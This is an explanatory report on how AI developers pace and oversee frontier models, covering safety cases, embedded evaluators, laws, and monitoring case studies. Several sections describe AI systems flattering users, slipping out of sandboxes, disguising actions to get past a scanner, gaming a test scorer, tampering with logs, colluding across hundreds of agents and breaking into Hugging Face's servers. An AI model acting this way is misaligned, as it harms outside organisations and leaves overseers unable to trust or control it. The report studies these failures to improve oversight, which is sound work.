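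| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks or AI research | An internal governance body | Approval of a safety case before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

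In these versions, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still said they would stop if safeguards were missing, much as Anthropic did until February. OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly. At all three companies, the people who sign off on these decisions answer to the company.

### Arguing that the next step is safe

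A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a safety case is required before development can continue, the developer must show that the system is safe enough, whereas a threshold policy lets development continue unless a test shows danger. Anthropic took a step toward requiring safety cases in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

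Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has proposed a version for one danger, a model that secretly works against its developers. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the developer must be able to claim four things with confidence:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
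- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- developers would detect it in the model's reasoning.

An auditor can challenge each claim separately, for instance by asking to see what the developer rewarded in training. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for withheld login credentials, and a company whose model had done this would at least need to explain it when defending the third claim. The fourth claim supports the rest, because a clean record is poor evidence if nobody would have noticed problems.

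Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making safety-case-based pacing the main way to slow AI development. Under such a system, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if they are not convinced. To set aside problems of implementation, he imagines a magic box that always correctly identifies whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Even with the box, he thinks it would be a mistake to block only the harmful deployments.

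Part of his reason is that a company close to building a dangerous model holds ideas, data and weights that thieves could take and use, even if the company itself never deploys anything harmful. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still go over, because the brakes work more slowly than expected. Other governments and companies have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas stopping now is convincing because it requires a sacrifice. A surprise pause may also leave too little time for an international agreement. Finally, companies would have an incentive not to release models, or to avoid testing them on tasks where they might behave badly, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

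Westover's other main objection is that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. They would also be under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on as before with a stamp of approval. He also fears that auditors would favour some companies over others and, to a lesser extent, that pauses would last too long. These fears are compatible, since arbitrary judgements can be either too lax or too strict.

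The best reply to the theft objection is that developers can make safety cases for training a model, storing it or letting staff use it, as well as for deploying it. Anthropic already recommends that developers across the industry argue that thieves and malicious employees could not use a model to cause a catastrophe, and the first of Apollo's claims concerns training. Stolen ideas remain a problem, because a thief can take them even from a company whose existing models are all harmless.

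The problem of braking distance is harder to solve. Auditors could demand the case before training begins and insist on a margin for surprises. But Anthropic tried to fix that margin at a factor of six and gave up because it could not measure it. Until someone can, auditors will not know how early to call a halt.

If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, honest auditors should refuse to approve it, even under pressure. Westover's prediction depends on auditors being weak, not on the logic of the safety case. It is therefore important that auditors are independent of the company and publish their reasons. Outsiders can at least dispute a written argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and then expected the company to revise the public version.

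Westover prefers fixed limits for now, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. These limits don't depend on a judgment about any particular model, so they are harder to argue away. Someone must still choose the limits and decide when to lift them, and Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. That science would naturally be used in safety cases. For now, a safety case works better as one reason to refuse a step than as sufficient reason to take one.

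### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such late testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. For many dangers, the company's habits also matter as much as the model, including whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do when it finds something.

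An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators in September 2026 and began with METR the following month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and report their conclusions. They must understand how tests can mislead and should not own shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

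According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, who ranked ways of releasing models in 2023 and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

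OpenAI has not gone as far. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, studying training, tests and internal use, with "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought it plausibly did meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord is looser than Altman's pledge, because a company can work with an auditor and still decide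 what the auditor sees.

Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers could not tell whether "We found no subversion" was based on access to every record of internal use or only on a sample picked by the company, which would be much weaker evidence.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go further. Embedded evaluators can make a bad decision embarrassing and may change the minds of those who make it. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge it. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has seen the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. Apollo Research's *Principles for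 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions. A company can also decline to renew a four-month pilot.

### What the law can stop

Developers cannot opt out of state laws in the same way. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits before, according to the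 law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these duties requires a developer to ask for permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. They let others see what the developer is doing, sometimes only after something has gone wrong. The penalties are also modest. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company decides what to promise in it, and has a reason to promise less because breaking a promise is illegal. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite its RSP without necessarily changing what a state can enforce.

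Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes federal legislation that would go further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would make risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators compulsory, and would limit the speed of development. He wants it to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability is not enough on its own. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company hesitate at a gate, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it is little use against a catastrophe that leaves no survivors to sue.

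Only someone with the legal power to forbid a step can stop a developer that wants to take it. In June 2026, the US government used an export control directive, which restricts what foreigners may receive, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, called the move unprecedented. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return 19 days after the order, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

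The power was fast and effective, but it was hardly a rule, because other companies could not learn from the order what they would have to fix before their own releases. Anthropic found no specific explanation of the government's concern in the letter. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to such tricks was probably impossible for any developer at present, so if one narrow trick is enough to justify a ban, no developer can be sure of avoiding a ban.

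Export law was also poorly suited to the danger because it distinguishes people by nationality, and an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but its wording left American staff free to keep using both models, including to build the next ones.

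## What has watching AI systems in use caught, and what has it missed?

Whoever decides at a gate, whether a chief executive, an auditor or a government, needs evidence of how the system behaves. Tests provide some of it, and watching the system at work is supposed to provide the rest. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of three occasions when its models behaved in ways it had not expected from its tests. In April 2025, it withdrew a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered users. In 2026, it suspended staff access to a model that kept getting around restrictions, and later discovered that agents it was testing had broken into another company's computers.

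In all three cases, somebody eventually noticed the fault. Faults that nobody notices go unreported, so these cases can show how watching succeeds or fails, but not how often it does either.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model behind it, GPT-4o, was already in general release, and OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024.

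OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages an update went through before it reached everyone. The company ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff experts also talked with the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared responses to it with responses to the old one.

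The April update did well on most automated tests, and users who tried it liked it. They were also more likely to return to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation based partly on interviews with employees.

The vibe check went less well, although accounts differ on how badly. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. According to Khaleej Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team also warned against the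 release.

Managers discounted either a vague unease, by OpenAI's account, or a fault that their own specialists had already named, by the employees' account. Either way, people who could have stopped the launch knew of the doubts and decided that users' approval outweighed them. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the favourable results.

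OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides paying people compliments, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

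The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could move this quickly because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where any user could recognise it, and because the company still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked useful but did harm together. One added a reward in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with a small group of users was a poor way to detect this because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on that measure.

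The company changed its release process as well as the model. It promised to block launches over behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and the other results looked good. It started adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial with volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

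Rolling back the April update did not remove sycophancy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI returned to the March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the same investigation, reports that Sam Altman and other company leaders began to receive puzzling emails that same month from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The leaders had therefore seen one of the first signs of a problem a month before the update.

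It is harder to judge whether the new release process works, because the public never sees the launches that the company blocks. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, OpenAI added stricter safeguards to its newer model, GPT-5, but also brought back a warmer tone, The Decoder reported.

### The model that kept trying

The second model had far fewer users. OpenAI had built it to work by itself for very long periods, and only some of its own staff could use it, under monitoring. It had already settled a well-known geometry problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible, but OpenAI announced that the model had disproved this.

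The persistence that helps with such problems also caused trouble. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a model can access. This model often looked for ways around those limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two main examples.

In the first, OpenAI was testing the model internally on a public contest task, which is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published an entry OpenAI had not meant to submit.

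OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several contestants had already read it. Six successive record-breaking entries credited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing in the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm and helped other people's research, but if the information had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

In the second example, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to get them. An automated scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, and wrote the same in its reasoning. A safeguard that checked one action at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable on its own. Someone who read the whole session could easily have seen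 what the model was doing.

OpenAI credited the discovery to its monitoring of a small group of users. Its account leaves out when the incidents and the pause happened and who first noticed the behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery took hours or weeks.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations, which imitated long sessions better than the old ones did. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and it trained this model to remember them for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole session. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

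OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This case is the closest of the three to the loop that Bieger and colleagues recommended in 2015. The developer kept the system at a limited stage, saw a fault, repaired it, tested the repair and cautiously continued. The order of events is encouraging, but the evidence that the repair worked is thin. All of it comes from OpenAI, which published no figures from the replay, and several weeks is a short time for rare behaviour to show up. The replay also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it could show that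 those faults had been dealt with but was a much weaker way to predict how the model would behave in new situations.

The label "low severity" deserves some caution too. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other computers without good reason and tried to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it gave a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running.

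### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July. The same day, its security staff found evidence that the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The company's reports do not identify it as the long-running model that paused a few weeks earlier, and the two may be different systems.

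The trouble began in training and continued in tests, before any ordinary use. The main test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally not enabled the safeguards for long-running models that it had just described. The company had learned to watch whole sessions in one part of its work but did not do so in a riskier part.

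OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the agents' communication back to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal server asking whether another agent could upload it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in these runs apart. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. The server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission.

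OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems noticed something on four occasions before the company understood what was going on.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The warning did not lead to an effective response |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after a security alert | Agents in a test using the server as a message board and a route to other systems | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
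| 5 July | Security staff, after the server had crashed | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | Unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests the same day |

The second and third rows suggest that the response was not well run. On 27 June, on-call staff had correctly worked out that agents were using the server to communicate. Yet when the server crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. They saw a compromised server and rebuilt it as they would have after any other intrusion, which wiped the message board only as a side effect.

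The repair held for about a day after testing resumed. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had patched the server but kept training the models that had learned to use the message board. The patch did not remove that learned behavior, and OpenAI's technical report supports the criticism by noting that the agents behind the new board had trained while the old one was available.

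Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for several of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Even the alarm on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, 69 days after the first message. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

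The response on 19 July was slow in another way. The alert came shortly after noon UTC, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. That would be a respectable response time against a human intruder, but in those hours agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets and gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. Some of this activity came from yet another internal model, which found material that the earlier agents had left behind.

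The warnings also don't show that OpenAI was watching carefully. The June alert went off because agents were scanning the network, and the July repair began because they had crashed a server by overloading it. If the agents had worked more quietly, OpenAI might have had neither warning. In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

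### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI allowed three investigators, including Cotra, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

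The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same findings, wrote that they had found a method of producing the answer to any task within four hours. They then reasoned that an automated scorer might check how they had got their answers. Most of their later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into finding out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the agents gained nothing from this.

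Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged the behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways, and they had a great deal of time and computing power to do so.

The agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the intended flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. Some refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went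 ahead after another agent told it to.

This matters for staged release because developers usually test agents separately. An agent that stops at a boundary when it is alone may cross it when it is among hundreds of others, and nobody had intended these agents to come into contact.

The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but it was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the company chose the period they studied. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and could ask for more data but not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

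Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read them. They did not catch it lying but could not rule this out, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

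Some agents had also tampered with the records. In at least 96 records, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer, and only rarely people. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its own scoring and monitoring systems ultimately use. The two findings may concern different records. Even so, a developer that watches its models through logs has to keep those logs where the models can't reach them.

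The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its response would work. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account for those questions.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the records of earlier training. The agents had often written down in plain words what they were doing. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant overall during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The agents' attempts to explore and exploit the computers around them had also increased.

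Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI says it patches most such shortcuts when it finds them, but they can be hard to distinguish from the clever solutions that developers often want a model to find.

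The fault could therefore have been seen in training, well before the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, and it used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests in which the attack began. The company calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

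That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but the claim relies on hindsight. For its review, OpenAI had improved its monitor specifically to find the kinds of behaviour it now knew about. A search for a known fault will look more reliable than a search for one nobody has thought of yet. The calculation also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they had not done on 27 June.

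OpenAI's response went much further than the repair in early July. It stopped the tests and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. The company had reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but six days later it found another version still running.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about how the models behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone. It had also concluded that an upcoming model, Astra,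 might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI called the slowdown "pacing", a word that safety experts had used in a public letter.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring, which covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. An overhead this large suggests why a company might leave monitoring off for tests it considers safely isolated.

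The company is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Tighter isolation is meant to keep a single break-in from opening a path to other systems.

There is little evidence so far about whether these changes work. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and found that the agents were less than 1% as likely to attack computers outside their task. This suggests that the test conditions contributed greatly to the incident. But developers sometimes have to remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, and they then depend on isolation and monitoring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect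 better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week and noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help other developers repeat the test under the same conditions and see whether their own models behave the same way.

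### Looking for the fault, and being able to stop

OpenAI dealt with its sycophantic chatbot in days but took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing. How well the faults were hidden explains little of this difference, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out their plans at length, while sycophancy is a matter of tone on which people can reasonably disagree.

Having someone look for the right kind of fault helped more. The team that doubted the chatbot had the job of judging its tone. The company had staff use the long-running model partly to see how it behaved. In the Hugging Face case, the security staff were looking for intruders and found a compromised server. A group of agents that left notes for one another did not look like an ordinary intrusion or a single model misbehaving. OpenAI acknowledged that such conduct does not always fit the usual categories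 of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may take people from several teams.

Word of a problem also has to reach someone who is able and willing to stop the work. Before the flattering chatbot launched, doubts reached people who could have delayed it, but their figures were favourable and nothing required them to wait. A team saw the agents' activity in late May, but what it knew never reached the leaders who handled the July incident in a form they could use. On-call staff had another chance to act in June, but they advised letting the test continue.

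OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work when one of its monitors raises the most serious kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would probably have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, because the staff on call had already confirmed that the activity was real. It would not have helped with the sighting in late May unless the team itself had raised an alarm. For such cases, OpenAI is writing separate rules on when employees must report what they see and who can order a halt.

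## If repairs go on until no fault is seen, is the system safe?

Stopping in time only gives a developer the chance to make a repair. The developer then tests the system again, repairs any faults found, and eventually finds none. Often that means the system has become safer. But the developer would also find none if a remaining fault were too rare to appear during testing, if the tests could not detect it, or if the last repair had trained the system not to show it.

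### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance of *n* sessions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. Statisticians often use 5% as the cutoff, so they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

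After 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service with ten million sessions a day could still have 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 sessions are too few to tell. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 30 million clean sessions.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the harm it does. Three thousand flattering answers a day are a nuisance, while one successful attack on a power grid is a disaster. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) suggests that the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI could exceed 10% even if every model did roughly what people intended on the vast majority of inputs, because of what the models did on the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion, tentatively suggesting that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently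 pursue large goals nobody gave them. A clean record is better evidence against a consistent fault than against a rare one, because a consistent fault has more chances to show.

The rule of three also assumes that somebody would recognise every failure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

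Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, filtering them for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but misleading failure rate, because all four incidents came from tests that a single outside partner had built.

How often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on the conditions it runs in. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Millions of email-writing sessions without a fault would not have predicted that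 rate.

A clean record also applies only to the model that was tested. A company might build ten models and find no severe hidden fault in any of them. If each model counts as one independent trial, and the company would certainly have noticed such a fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the eleventh model has one is still about 26%. (With so few trials, the exact figure is a little below 3/*n*.) The company may have good reasons to expect a lower risk, such as similar training methods. But a more capable eleventh model may be able to do things that none of the others had the skill to attempt.

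### Putting up bumpers

Developers therefore need something better than a long run of uneventful use. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes surrounding a model with many different checks. The name comes from the barriers that keep a badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic expected its first attempts to align a powerful model to go wrong, and wanted to catch and correct the errors.

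The plan starts with a pretrained model. Developers fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it at several points. They use many methods in parallel, such as examining the model's internal computations, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and prompting it out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems so difficult.

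The company keeps monitoring the model after its staff and customers start using it, and retrains it if there is a serious warning. This is the loop of building, observing and repairing that Bieger and colleagues had in mind, with more attention to the quality of the observation.

Anthropic based the plan on two hypotheses. One is that the warnings are fairly likely to stop after a reasonably small number of attempts. The other is that a model that reaches that point is very likely to be aligned. Both concern systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, built under time pressure. Anthropic said it was not certain of either.

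The second hypothesis matters more for safety because, if it is wrong, the developer gets a clean result and releases a dangerous model. An error in the first is less dangerous, because the developer never gets a clean result and so at least knows there is a problem.

Anthropic thought that no single check would be reliable enough, but that half a dozen good ones together should be. To evade them all, a model of this kind would have to plan harm without leaving traces in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internal activity that researchers can interpret. It would also have to tell real opportunities for harm from a great many artificial ones, without being much cleverer than the people who regularly spot-checked its work.

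As evidence, Anthropic said it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is encouraging, but the evidence includes only misalignment that someone has discovered. The Hugging Face break-in supports the claim in one respect, because OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans and a monitor could have read them. It also shows that a method for catching misalignment can exist but not be used where it is needed.

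According to the essay, the plan gives up any highly confident, principled argument that a model is safe. Anthropic also acknowledged that warnings can be ambiguous, since a test may not show whether a model made a mistake or meant to do harm. Each new attempt could be slow and expensive, and competitors or regulators might not leave enough time. Both hypotheses are likely to start failing with systems that reason much better than people. Existing methods may no longer align such a system, and it might find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of.

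The plan is therefore aimed mainly at a world where alignment is hard but not too hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly thinks the company's approach is great if the problems are within its range, but that otherwise "things look rather grim for everyone."

### When several checks are better than one

An example with invented numbers shows how much the plan depends on having different checks. Suppose 20% of newly trained models have a serious hidden fault, and a check catches the fault 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are sound and 200 are faulty. The check misses 60 of the faulty ones, so 860 models pass, and about 7% of those are faulty.

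Now suppose there are three checks, each of which misses 30% of faults independently of the others. All three miss a given fault only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). About 5 faulty models pass along with the 800 sound ones, so the chance that a passing model is faulty falls to about 0.7%. But if the same 60 faulty models get past all three checks, the second and third add nothing and the chance stays at 7%.

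Real checks will fall somewhere in between. If just one fault in twenty is of a kind that all three checks miss, the chance that a passing model is faulty rises from 0.7% to about 1.9%. Adding more checks that miss the same kind of fault could never bring it below 1.2%.

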